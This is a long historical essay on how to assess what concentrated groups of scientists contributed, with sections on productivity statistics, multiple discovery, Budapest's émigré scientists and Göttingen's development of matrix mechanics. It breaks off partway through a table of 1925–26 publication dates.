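# Concentrated groups of exceptional scientists, from Göttingen to Los Alamos and Bell Labs

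## How to judge what a concentrated group of scientists added

Several times in the twentieth century, an unusually large number of first-rate scientists gathered in one place, and some of the century's best-known advances came from these groups. Physicists at the University of Göttingen worked out quantum mechanics in the 1920s. During the Second World War, mathematicians at Bletchley Park in England broke German ciphers, while laboratories in Massachusetts and New Mexico developed radar and the atomic bomb. Soon after the war, physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor. Judging what such a group added is harder than it looks from these successes, because it requires estimating what the same people would have done apart, or what other people would have done with the same money.

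| Place | Years | Rough size | Who paid | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen (mathematics and physics) | 1920s to 1933 | Some dozens of professors, assistants and visitors | Prussian state, with some Rockefeller money | Matrix mechanics, the first full version of quantum mechanics (1925) |
| Bletchley Park | 1939–1945 | About 9,000 staff by 1945, few of them mathematicians | British government | Regular reading of Enigma and other enciphered German messages |
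| MIT Radiation Laboratory | 1940–1945 | About 4,000 at its peak | US government | Microwave radar |
| Los Alamos | 1943–1945 | A few thousand staff | US Army | The first atomic bombs (1945) |
| Bell Labs | 1925–1984 | Several thousand, later over 20,000 | American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) | Transistor (1947), information theory (1948) |

All five groups had remarkable people and far better backing than most scientists of the time. Since they had both talent and support, we cannot tell from their successes alone which of the two mattered. The table also includes only successful groups. Nobody compiles lists of able, well-funded groups that produced little, and without them it is easy to attribute the famous groups' success to a formula that failed elsewhere.

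### The long tail of scientific output

Scientists differ widely in how much they publish, wherever they work. In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. He found that the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. Under this law, for every 1,000 authors with one paper there are about 250 with two, 111 with three and 10 with ten. Coile (1977) noted in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* that around 60 per cent of all authors contributed only one paper.

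If the series is extended to 31 papers, where the law predicts about one author, the roughly 5 per cent of authors with at least ten papers have written 30 per cent of the total. An institute that hired only from that 5 per cent would have a staff averaging 16 papers each, against 2.5 for authors overall. It would look more than six times as productive as its neighbours even if its staff had never helped one another.

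Lotka's inverse-square law is only an approximation, and it predicts too many highly prolific authors. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted Lotka's chemistry data, in which the largest count was 346 papers, and found that a curve with a cutoff fitted significantly better. The cutoff multiplies the power law by about e^(−0.0173n), where n is the number of papers. This reduces the expected number of authors with five papers by 8 per cent and the expected number with a hundred papers by 82 per cent. Modern data have a similar shape. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, examined 26,876 holders of a competitive Brazilian research fellowship and found that their publication counts followed a lognormal distribution, which also has a long upper tail. So even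 among winners of a national competition, a minority does much of the publishing.

Counting papers is a crude measure because it gives Werner Heisenberg's 1925 paper, which began matrix mechanics, the same weight as a paper reporting a routine measurement of a melting point. But the inequality between scientists is large enough that star scientists, those in the top few per cent of a field by output or citations, are a real group, and a director who can recruit them has a great advantage before any work begins.

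### Selection, peer effects and resources

Selection means that a place looks productive because able people went there or someone chose them, whatever the place did for them afterwards. A peer effect is the change in one scientist's output that the presence of able colleagues causes. A laboratory may also succeed because of its resources, such as the best equipment, or its organisation, if managers put people on the right problem and keep them there.

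If a group succeeded only because it selected exceptional scientists, gathering them in one town moves discoveries there from other towns and leaves the world's total unchanged. If the scientists made each other more productive, gathering them would raise the total. If the group succeeded mostly because of its resources, a government could get much the same result by giving the money to competent people who are not stars.

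Productive scientists tend to have many collaborators, which could reflect peer effects, but Frota and colleagues conclude that high output more plausibly brings collaborators than the reverse. Among the Brazilian researchers, the correlation between papers and distinct coauthors was 0.74, with both on a logarithmic scale. To infer the direction of influence, Frota and colleagues grouped the researchers in two ways. When they grouped them by number of papers, the average number of coauthors rose smoothly, roughly as the 1.3 power of the paper count, and the spread around each average followed the pattern of a simple chance process. When they grouped them by number of coauthors instead, this regularity largely disappeared.

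This slightly favours selection. The method uses career totals, so it can't show which quantity changed first, and it has no outside event that changed one without changing the other. The direction was clear in the physical sciences, engineering and biology, and undecided elsewhere. Frota and colleagues also cite Lorenzo Ductor's panel study of economists, in which coauthorship did raise productivity. Coauthor lists also miss much of what people praise in a great department, such as colleagues who talk someone out of a bad idea over lunch.

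The aim is to estimate the counterfactual contribution of a person or group, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. For a discovery, the natural measure is how many years later it would otherwise have been made. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they look for events that come close to removing one factor while leaving the others in place.

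The most useful evidence comes from departments that suddenly lose their best scientists for reasons unrelated to their work, as German departments did when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars in 1933. If the remaining colleagues publish as before, the department has lost only the departed scientists' own papers, as we would expect if the group had simply gathered people who were already productive. If the remaining colleagues' work declines too, the departed scientists had been helping them, unless the department's loss of grants or students in the same year explains the decline.

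Sudden losses of buildings and equipment help show how much facilities contribute to research. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the bombing of German universities and found that losing scientists did more damage than a proportionate loss of facilities, and that only the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler studied fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, work that the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition summarised in *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021). Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost specialised equipment and materials, built up over years for one line of research, suffered a large and persistent fall in output. A comparison of scientists with buildings does not capture the loss of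 such equipment, which is much harder to replace than a lecture hall.

Comparing a group with its rivals is a rougher test. Germany's wartime uranium project had Heisenberg and other capable physicists but produced neither a bomb nor a working reactor, so a few brilliant people were not sufficient. It is hard to tell how much each difference mattered, because the German project differed from the American one in money, industrial priority, exposure to bombing and the number of physicists its own government had driven abroad.

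### Multiple discovery

A more radical doubt about concentrated groups is that somebody else would have made their discoveries anyway. Multiple discovery, in which people independently find the same result at about the same time, is common. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases.

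The American sociologist Robert Merton built a theory on the list, arguing in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. One of his examples, recounted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Others made them again without knowing of his work. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

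The strongest form of the thesis, that every discovery is in principle a multiple, is almost impossible to refute. If only one person made a discovery, a defender can always say that others would have made it too had it not been published first. Merton seems to have seen this difficulty, since *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

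Two recent studies have tried to improve on lists. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. Papers that displaced the same work counted as a multiple discovery. If many researchers each had a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, as Merton's model assumed, the number of finders per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which discoveries with many finders are very rare. Li and colleagues found far more of these than the model predicts, both in their own data and in Merton's 264 cases and two other collections. They take this to support Merton's main claim but refute his mathematical model.

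Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched physics journals for pairs of papers from the same year that later research had used in nearly the same way. They checked by hand the 80 papers from these pairs that had more than 300 citations each. Thirty-four reported independent simultaneous discoveries, and 30 were by authors who had spread one finding over several papers. The 34 show that simultaneous discoveries are easy to find among important physics papers, but they can't be used to estimate how common such discoveries are among breakthroughs, because the search selected pairs that already looked like simultaneous discoveries.

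Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, read simultaneous discoveries as evidence that breakthroughs owe less to singular genius than to many people searching the same frontier. That reading is fair, but it assumes the discoverers were independent, and often they were not fully so. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) points out that half-formed ideas travel as gossip until they reach someone ready to act on them. Li and colleagues say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix, yet James Watson and Francis Crick had drawn on Franklin's X-ray data. If much of the gossip starts at a leading centre, removing that centre would slow its competitors too, so the existence of a competitor is a poor guide to what the world would have lost without the centre.

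Merton also concluded that the community of scientists is "dispersed rather than a geographically compact collectivity", which complicates the case for great laboratories. The peers who matter most to the best scientists may work elsewhere. Merton cited a survey of American psychologists in which the especially productive ones were more likely than a comparison group to care about the opinion of outstanding psychologists elsewhere rather than that of their local colleagues.

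Even if Merton is right that nearly every discovery would eventually have come from someone, a group may still have made a large difference by getting there early. Breaking a cipher in 1947 would not have helped a convoy in 1941. Merton accepted the point about speed, and described a scientific genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". On that view, one exceptional person does over a career what would otherwise take many people, and without that person the discoveries would come later.

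Scientists who independently make the same discovery may also produce different versions of it. In 1936 Alonzo Church at Princeton and Alan Turing at Cambridge each proved that no general procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are provable. Church used an abstract notation for functions. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that one such machine could imitate all the others. His version is much closer to a description of a computer. Li and colleagues remark that science would still have advanced if Church's framework had won. That is probably true, but the computer might have taken longer to develop.

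### Inputs that need each other

Even a perfect estimate of what would have happened without a group's scientists would not show how to divide the credit between them and their equipment. Scientists and equipment are complementary inputs, so the scarcer one limits what the group can do, and adding more of the other helps little. If ten astronomers are already queuing for an observatory's only telescope, an eleventh astronomer would add almost nothing, but a second telescope would help a great deal.

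Shares of credit therefore need not add up to 100 per cent. There would have been no bomb in 1945 without the physicists at Los Alamos, and no nuclear weapon can be made without fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium). Each was responsible for the whole result, in the sense that the project would have failed without it. Asking what percentage of the bomb was due to talent makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

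When separate teams make the same discovery, it can be easy to miss that they all depended on scarce equipment. In November 1974 two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle on the same day. Evidently neither team was indispensable, but each used a large American accelerator, and an equally gifted physicist without access to one could not have competed.

How much another exceptional scientist adds depends on what other resources are available. Work on quantum mechanics in 1925 required salaries, journals, blackboards and some good spectroscopic data. Many universities had these, so the shortage was of people able to do the work. At Los Alamos, however, the designers had to wait for factories in Tennessee and Washington State to produce enriched uranium and plutonium.

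## Where Budapest's émigré physicists and mathematicians came from

A surprising number of the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb and the first computers grew up in Budapest. The best known are Theodore von Kármán, who specialised in aerodynamics, the physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, and the mathematician John von Neumann. Hargittai, in *The Martians of Science*, limits the group to these five. Others add the mathematicians George Pólya and Paul Erdős, or Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography. The economist David Friedman lists twenty-three people.

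The nickname "Martians" comes from a joke about a question the physicist Enrico Fermi liked to ask: if so many planets could support life, why has nobody visited us? In the best-known version, Szilard answered that the aliens were already here and called themselves Hungarians. Marx gives several variants in *The Martians' Vision of the Future* and thinks the joke probably started at Los Alamos.

### Budapest after 1867

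In 1867 the Habsburg emperor, weakened by lost wars, gave Hungary its own government within an Austro-Hungarian monarchy. Hungarian Jews received full civil rights the same year, which allowed them to teach in high schools and universities. Budapest grew from about 270,000 people in 1869 to 880,000 in 1910 (Frank, 2011, *Teaching and Learning Science in Hungary, 1867–1945*). By 1900 between a fifth and a quarter of the city's people were Jewish.

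The Hungarian nobility kept the civil service and the army for itself and left the professions open to others. It also had a political reason to welcome Jews who adopted the Hungarian language, because Hungarians were a minority in large parts of the kingdom. According to Frank, the first assimilated Jewish families concentrated on making money, and the next generation turned to scholarship because a professorship or a seat in the Academy of Sciences brought social acceptance. Von Neumann's father was a banker and Teller's was a lawyer. Von Kármán's father, Mór Kármán, was the country's leading expert on education.

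Families like these usually had their children taught at home until about the age of ten. *Scientific Creativity in Hungarian Context* (Palló, 2005) describes private teachers for reading, arithmetic, music and languages, who could go at the child's own pace. The boys then entered a gimnázium, the academic high school that led to university.

### Schools, a journal and a competition

Two of the Budapest schools became famous. Mór Kármán founded the Minta ("model") gimnázium in 1872, after the government had sent him to Leipzig to study how Germany trained its teachers. His son remembered learning Latin at the Minta by copying inscriptions from the city's statues and working out the grammar from them. In mathematics, pupils plotted Hungary's wheat harvests and discussed their rate of change, which brought them close to calculus. The Lutheran gimnázium, known as the Fasori after its street,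 admitted dozens of able Jewish boys every year. About two-thirds of its teachers published regularly in the journals of their fields, and its mathematics teacher, László Rátz, was a pioneer in bringing calculus into high schools.

Keen pupils anywhere in the country could also read KöMaL, a monthly mathematics journal for high schools. Dániel Arany, a teacher in Győr, started it in 1894 after seeing a similar journal in Paris, and Rátz edited it from 1896. It published problems and the best solution to each, with the pupil's name and school. Gábor Szegő, later a professor at Stanford, recalled in his preface to Kürschák's *Hungarian Problem Book I* (1963) that he had waited eagerly for each issue and envied pupils who had found neater solutions than his.

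The Eötvös competition, named after the physicist Loránd Eötvös, began in the same year. Pupils who had just finished high school solved three problems under supervision and could use any books they liked. The problems required ingenuity but no calculus. The first problem, in 1894, was to prove that 2x + 3y and 9x + 5y are divisible by 17 for the same whole numbers x and y. Four times the first expression plus the second is 17x + 17y, a multiple of 17, so if 17 divides either expression, it must divide the other.

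The organisers awarded two prizes a year. Of the 24 winners up to 1905 whom Kürschák lists, at least five became internationally known: von Kármán and the mathematicians Lipót Fejér, Dénes Kőnig, Alfréd Haar and Marcel Riesz. That is a high rate for an examination taken at about eighteen. It shows that the competition was good at finding talent, but not whether preparing for it made anyone more talented.

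It is easy to imagine all five Martians passing through the same few institutions, but their records differ.

| | Born | High school | Eötvös prize | Where he joined German science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Kármán | 1881 | Minta | 1898 | Göttingen |
| Szilard | 1898 | A reáliskola, specialising in science and modern languages | 1916 | Berlin |
| Wigner | 1902 | Fasori | No contest in his year, 1920 | Berlin |
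| Von Neumann | 1903 | Fasori | No contest in his year, 1921 | Berlin |
| Teller | 1908 | Minta | 1925 | Leipzig |

Rátz taught Wigner and von Neumann, but neither won the Eötvös prize. The three winners went to other schools. Popular accounts sometimes credit von Neumann with an Eötvös prize, but the archive *Kürschák/Eötvös Competition problems* has no contest for 1919, 1920 or 1921. KöMaL can't have done much for Wigner or von Neumann either, since the dates in Kántor-Varga's *Biographies* imply that it stopped in 1914, when Wigner was eleven and von Neumann was ten, and restarted only in 1924. *Biographies* also names John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, as a pupil of Rátz, although Rátz's 35 years at the school ended when Harsanyi was about five.

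The university mathematicians József Kürschák, Mihály Fekete and Szegő tutored von Neumann outside school when he was a boy. Erdős's parents, both mathematics teachers, taught him at home, and he later became one of KöMaL's most successful problem solvers.

### The quota of 1920 and the move abroad

Before the First World War, ambitious Hungarian mathematicians often went to Göttingen or Berlin for a year or two and then came home. Fejér did this and became the most influential mathematician in Budapest. After the war, they had much less reason to return, because Austria-Hungary collapsed in 1918, a communist government held power for a few months in 1919, and a violent anti-Semitic reaction followed.

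In 1920 Hungary's new right-wing regime passed the numerus clausus law, which limited each religious and ethnic group's share of university places to its share of the population. Jews made up about 6 per cent of the population within Hungary's new borders but a far larger share of university students, so the law shut many of them out. According to *Approaches to Interwar Hungarian Migrations, 1919–1945* (Frank, 2012), many of those excluded then went to German-speaking universities, where they already knew the language. A smaller number of non-Jews also left, including the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi.

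The quota itself only partly explains why the five left. Von Kármán had moved to Göttingen before the war, and Szilard had reached Berlin before the law passed. Von Neumann enrolled at the University of Budapest in 1921, with the quota in force, but studied chemical engineering in Berlin and then Zurich, returning at the end of each term to sit his mathematics examinations. Poor career prospects in Hungary probably mattered more than the difficulty of getting a degree there. Palló notes that families steered gifted sons towards practical subjects that would earn a living in any country, which is why Wigner also trained as a chemical engineer.

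In Germany they joined some of the best physicists in the world. Szilard, Wigner and von Neumann attended the physics colloquia in Berlin, and Teller worked in Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig. Von Kármán, Wigner and von Neumann had already taken posts in the United States when Hitler came to power in 1933. Szilard and Teller then had to leave Germany, and both eventually moved to the United States too.

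### Why Budapest, and why then

The schools are the most popular explanation. The Intrinsic Perspective, an online magazine, quotes von Neumann's biographer Norman Macrae, who called Hungarian education the most brilliant the world has seen. The teachers at the best schools were unusual, since many did research and some became professors. But the pupils were unusual too, and selecting such pupils would make a school look good even if its teaching were ordinary. Palló, who is much less impressed by the schools, says they generally taught the humanities better than science. He says that at best they tolerated boys like Wigner and von Kármán, and that Teller's school did not tolerate him.

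Competitions were not essential either. Szegő observed that they were almost absent from academic life in Germany, though mathematics had flourished there for two hundred years.

The schools were new enough to explain why the cluster began, but the competition and the journal still exist, so they do not explain why it ended. In mathematics it hardly ended. Hungary later produced László Lovász and Endre Szemerédi, both born in the 1940s and both winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Good schools and contests probably helped Hungarian mathematics, which would fit Pólya's remark that mathematics is "the cheapest science", but a different explanation is needed for the physicists.

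Family and class account for the dates better. A Jewish family that gained its rights in 1867 and made its money over the next twenty years would have had sons ready for a gimnázium around 1900. This explanation also fits the end of the period, because the quota closed the universities to many younger Jews and the Holocaust killed many of those who would have followed. But it is hard to separate from schooling. Von Kármán attended a school his own father had founded, so nobody can say how much he owed to the school and how much to his father.

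#### The genetic hypothesis

In 2006 Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending proposed a genetic explanation for the success of Ashkenazi Jews, the Jews of central and eastern Europe, in intellectual work. They put the group's average IQ at 112 to 115, against about 100 for Europeans generally. They argued that for some 800 years most Ashkenazi Jews worked in finance, trade and management, and that those who did well raised more children to adulthood. Genes that favoured intelligence would therefore have spread, even if some caused disease in children who inherited two copies. Sickle-cell anaemia persists in a similar way, because a single copy of its gene protects against malaria.

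The blogger Scott Alexander found this convincing and applied it to Budapest in *The Atomic Bomb Considered As Hungarian High School Science Fair Project* (2017). As evidence that disease genes raise intelligence, he cites a finding that people with Gaucher's disease, which is common among Ashkenazi Jews, were about 15 times as likely as the average Israeli to work in occupations such as science and engineering. He also cites a group of 14 patients with torsion dystonia, another inherited disease, who had an average IQ of 121.

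This is weak support for a large claim. Fourteen patients is a very small sample, and people with Gaucher's disease have two copies of the gene, whereas the theory depends on an advantage for carriers, who have one. A better test would compare carriers with siblings who lack the gene, but Alexander cites no such comparison. The diseases also have a simpler explanation. Ashkenazi Jews descend from a small medieval population, and in a small population a harmful gene can become common by chance.

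Palló had already objected to genetic accounts of Hungarian talent in general, arguing that nobody had measured an excess of gifted people in Hungary or identified a biological event that could have caused one. A reader from Budapest who replied to Friedman noted in the theory's favour that a small difference in averages becomes a large one at the extremes. If abilities follow a normal distribution, raising the average by half a standard deviation makes people four standard deviations above the old average about seven times as common. The arithmetic is correct, but it would also hold if the difference came from tutoring.

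Palló counts eight Nobel laureates who grew up in Hungary, and three of them, Szent-Györgyi, Georg von Békésy and Philipp Lenard, were not Jewish. Alexander wrote that every notable Hungarian he had picked turned out to be Jewish, and from this he wrongly concluded that Hungarian schools had done nothing for anyone else.

Even if the genetic hypothesis were true, it would explain little about Budapest. In 1933 Poland had about 3 million Jews and Hungary 500,000, yet the two lists of prominent Jewish physicists on the bomb project that Alexander consulted each contain four Hungarians and only two or three Poles. Genes also can't explain why these scientists appeared when they did, since a population's genes change very little in one generation. Alexander recognises both problems and turns to emancipation and prosperity, which would explain about as much without the genetics.

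#### Emigration and hindsight

Von Neumann's own explanation was "a feeling of extreme insecurity" that forced people to produce something unusual or face extinction. In a book review on Astral Codex Ten, his later blog, Alexander objected that this described Jews everywhere. Marx records a more modest version from the physicist Nicholas Kurti, another émigré from Budapest. Kurti did not think the Hungarians were much more talented than their Western fellow students, but they knew they could not go back, so they could not risk wasting what talent they had.

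Emigration also selected for ability. An average chemist from Budapest had little chance of a post in Berlin and even less of one at Princeton, so the Hungarians whom American scientists met were exceptional. Haar stayed in Hungary, as did Marcel Riesz's brother Frigyes, one of the founders of functional analysis, and neither is counted among the Martians. This selection explains why the group became so visible in the 1930s, but not why Hungary had so many scientists good enough to get posts abroad.

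Emigration may also have made them better scientists. Palló points out that the established fields in Germany had little room for newcomers, while quantum and nuclear physics were new and more open to them. Hungary offered young physicists nothing comparable. Emigrating gave them resources they lacked at home, such as large laboratories and expert colleagues.

Some of the mystery comes from deciding in hindsight who belongs to the group. Palló's list of eight laureates grows to fourteen if it includes people of Hungarian descent, such as Milton Friedman, who was born in the United States. The five Martians are easier to present as a group because they were friends and four of them worked on the atomic bomb. A list of the laureates would instead run from Lenard, born in 1862, to the chemist George Oláh, born in 1927, with no obvious start or end around 1900.

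Chance and hindsight probably do not explain the whole group, though von Neumann's talent may simply have been luck. Four of the five were born within about ten years of one another in a city of fewer than a million people. But nobody has counted how many other cities could have supplied an equally striking story, so we can't say how unlikely this one was. The best explanation seems to be that emancipation and rising wealth gave a large group of families access to intensive education for the first time, and emigration then took the ablest of their sons to places where they could use that education.

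### Talent that worked elsewhere

Budapest trained these men, but it never had a concentrated group of working scientists as Göttingen did. Von Kármán had left before Teller was born, and the five did their major work in Germany and the United States. In the wider circle, however, Békésy developed his prize-winning theory of hearing in Hungary, and Szent-Györgyi won his Nobel Prize while working in Szeged, though with American money and after a long stay in Cambridge. On the whole, Budapest provides evidence about the supply of talent but little about what talented people gain from working together.

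The young mathematicians around Erdős come closest to showing such a gain. They included Pál Turán, George Szekeres and Esther Klein. According to Kántor-Varga, Erdős found these friends among KöMaL's problem solvers. They met in Budapest in the early 1930s to work on problems together. One that Klein posed, about finding convex polygons among points on a plane, led to a well-known 1935 paper by Erdős and Szekeres.

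## How Göttingen's mathematicians and physicists produced quantum mechanics

Göttingen was a small town with the best mathematics department in Germany. In 1925 three physicists there, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan, wrote the first full version of quantum mechanics, the theory of how electrons and atoms behave. Within months Paul Dirac in Cambridge and Erwin Schrödinger in Zurich had equivalent theories. Because nearly every step has a date and the rivals were so close behind, we can make a fair estimate of what the Göttingen group added.

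### The mathematicians and their money

Felix Klein, who became professor of mathematics at Göttingen in 1886, built the department. He played a large part in appointing David Hilbert, and Hermann Minkowski and Carl Runge followed. Students called the four "die Bonzen", the big shots. In 1898 Klein founded the Göttingen Association, through which manufacturers paid for institutes and equipment in applied mathematics and physics. Hilbert used his many offers from other universities to bargain for better conditions at Göttingen, according to Meyer-Spasche's *Book review of Arne Schirrmacher. Establishing Quantum Physics in Göttingen* (2021).

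Hilbert was Göttingen's intellectual centre. His famous 1900 list of unsolved problems included putting physics on an axiomatic basis, and he later kept a young physicist as an assistant to teach him the latest physics. Born came as a student in 1904 on a friend's advice. According to Schönhammer's *Max Born, Göttingen and Quantum Mechanics*, Born got to know Hilbert by taking lecture notes good enough for the department's reading room. Hilbert suggested a thesis problem, but Born made no progress on it. Klein then proposed that he compete for a prize on the stability of elastic wires, and was furious when Born said the subject did not interest him. Born gave in, won the prize and got his doctorate for the essay.

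Paul Wolfskehl, a mathematician from a banking family, had left 100,000 marks for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and until someone proved it, the university could spend the interest on guest lecturers. In June 1922 it used the money to bring Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, from Copenhagen for seven lectures. Arnold Sommerfeld came from Munich with his twenty-year-old student Heisenberg. After the third lecture Heisenberg asked a question that Bohr could not answer directly, and the two discussed it on a long walk in the hills above the town.

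By then Richard Courant, a former assistant of Hilbert's, was taking over Klein's role as organiser. He ran the mathematics institute, edited a series of advanced textbooks and wrote his own books with a team of assistants. Emmy Noether, who had arrived in 1915, led a school of abstract algebra, the study of systems of objects defined only by the rules for combining them. She was paid very little for this work and never became a full professor. Her pupil Bartel van der Waerden later wrote the textbook that spread her approach around the world.

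### One room and a seminar

The physicists were much poorer. Woldemar Voigt, professor of theoretical physics until the war, spent a good part of his salary on laboratory equipment. Meyer-Spasche says this lack of money made it very hard to find excellent successors for Voigt and his colleague Eduard Riecke. Peter Debye, who had replaced Voigt, left for Zurich in 1920. Sommerfeld turned down the vacant chair, and the university offered it to Born, who made the ministry create another professorship for his friend James Franck, an experimenter. Physics then had four institutes. The University of Göttingen's *100 Years Institute for Theoretical Physics* lists them as Franck's, Born's, Robert Pohl's for experimental physics and Max Reich's for applied electricity.

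Born (1975), in *Max Born on Physics in Göttingen in the 1920s and Early 1930s*, recalled that his institute had only one small room, one assistant and a half-time secretary. He tried to keep some experiments going, but kept to theory after a student's vacuum pump broke and mercury dripped through the ceiling into the study of Pohl, who was terrified of mercury poisoning.

Franck, Pohl and Born took turns chairing a joint seminar, which drew astronomers, chemists, engineers and often the mathematicians. Members interrupted the speaker and criticised "ruthlessly", and the professors welcomed silly questions so that students would dare to speak. Born wrote that many important results were first announced there. He was remembering his own department fondly, but the habits he describes are specific and would have let a young physicist find a mistake in an afternoon, before publication.

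Born's first assistant was Wolfgang Pauli, another of Sommerfeld's students. The American banker Henry Goldman paid for the post. Pauli disliked small-town life and left for Hamburg after about six months. Heisenberg, the group's most gifted young theorist, replaced him. Jordan took his doctorate with Born in 1924.

### Heisenberg's multiplication rule

They wanted to replace Bohr's theory of the atom. In 1913 Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and that it emits light when it drops from one level to a lower one. The frequency of the light is the difference in energy divided by h, Planck's constant. The theory gave the right colours for hydrogen but failed for helium, the next simplest atom. In November 1924 Born finished a book on the old theory and called it "Volume 1", because Volume 2 was to contain the correct theory, which he thought might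 take some years to find.

Heisenberg spent that winter in Copenhagen with Bohr and Bohr's assistant Hendrik Kramers, working on how atoms scatter light. He was back in Göttingen by April 1925. In June severe hay fever drove him to Helgoland, a treeless island in the North Sea, where he made his breakthrough.

Heisenberg stopped describing the electron's orbit, which nobody could observe, and worked with the light that atoms emit. Each jump between two energy levels has a frequency and a strength. He replaced the electron's position with a table of numbers, one for each pair of levels, that give the strengths of the jumps. To calculate energies he needed the square of the position, so he had to decide how to multiply one such table by another.

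Heisenberg found the answer in the frequencies. When hydrogen drops from its third level to its second, it emits 1.9 electronvolts of energy, and from the second to the first, 10.2. A direct drop from the third to the first emits 12.1, the sum of the two. Walter Ritz had stated the general rule in his Göttingen thesis of 1903. Multiplying two oscillations also adds their frequencies. So to find the entry for the jump from level 3 to level 1 in the product, Heisenberg multiplied the entry for 3 to 2 by the entry for 2 to 1, did the same for every other intermediate level, and added up the results. He noticed that, oddly, x times y did not always equal y times x under this rule.

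Heisenberg was unsure of his manuscript's worth. On 9 July he sent it to Pauli, writing that "maybe more gifted people" could make something reasonable of it. He then gave it to Born, asked him to publish it if it made sense, and left for a walking tour in the Alps.

The principle of using only observable quantities may have mattered less to the discovery than Heisenberg's paper suggests. Schirrmacher (2019), in *Göttingen's Multiple Avenues Towards Quantum Mechanics*, calls it an "ex post facto statement", a justification added afterwards. Born and Jordan had stated a similar principle in a paper that reached the same journal on 11 June. That paper also worked with pairs of energy levels and the strengths of the jumps between them, so the group was already using parts of Heisenberg's approach.

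### What Born and Jordan added

After about a week Born realised that the strange rule was ordinary matrix multiplication, which he had learned as a student in Breslau. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is found by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. Mathematicians had used matrices since the nineteenth century, but Heisenberg and most other physicists did not know them.

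The order of multiplication matters even for very small matrices. Let A be the two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let B be the one with a 1 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then AB has a single 1 in the top left corner, and BA has a single 1 in the bottom right.

Born then guessed the formula that became the basis of the theory:

pq − qp = h/2πi

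Here q is the matrix for the electron's position, p is the matrix for its momentum (its mass times its velocity), and i is the square root of −1. The right-hand side stands for a matrix with h/2πi along the diagonal from top left to bottom right and zeros everywhere else. Planck's constant, h, is tiny, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so for a thrown ball the difference between pq and qp is too small to notice. But in an atom it determines which energies an electron can have. In 1927 Heisenberg published his uncertainty principle, that a particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharply defined. It follows from the same formula.

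Heisenberg's paper contained the diagonal entries of pq − qp in another form. Born guessed that the off-diagonal entries were zero, and he and Jordan set out to prove it. They showed from the equations of motion that pq − qp does not change with time. But each off-diagonal entry corresponds to a jump between two different energies and oscillates at the frequency of that jump, so it can stay constant only if it is zero.

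Born later recalled that he had first asked Pauli to work on this with him, and that Pauli refused. Jordan was an excellent substitute because he had learned matrix algebra while helping Courant prepare a textbook, *Methods of Mathematical Physics* (1924). With finite matrices the diagonal entries of pq − qp always add up to zero, as they do for AB − BA in the example, so p and q must be infinite. Infinite matrices raise problems of rigour that Born and Jordan mostly ignored.

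Heisenberg learned about matrices in Copenhagen that September, extended the formula to systems with many degrees of freedom and corrected the way Born and Jordan had defined a derivative. The three then wrote a long paper, known as the three-man paper, which set out the general theory and its treatment of rotation. Born could draw on work by Hilbert and his pupils for the mathematics of infinite matrices.

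Each of the three supplied something the others lacked. Heisenberg had the physical idea and the habits of thought he had picked up in Munich and Copenhagen. Born recognised the mathematics and had been looking for a new mechanics for years, and Jordan had the technique to work it out quickly. But they did much of the work apart. Heisenberg had his main idea on an island, and he was away while Born and Jordan wrote their paper. Born was already in the United States when the three-man paper reached the journal. Noether's algebraists, experts on systems of this kind, had no known part in the work.

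### The rivals

Schönhammer gives the dates on which the journals received the main papers.

| Received | Author and place | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1925 | Heisenberg, Göttingen | The multiplication rule |
| 27 September 1925 | Born and Jordan, Göttingen | Matrices and the formula for pq − qp |
| 7 November 1925 | Dirac, Cambridge | The same algebra, without matrices |
| 16 November 1925 | Born, Heisenberg and Jordan | The general theory |
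| 17 January 1926 | Pauli, Hamburg | The energy levels of hydrogen from matrix mechanics |
| 27 January 1926 | Schrödinger, Zurich | Wave mechanics and the hydrogen levels |
| 18 March 1926 | Schrödinger, Zurich | Proof that the two theories are equivalent |

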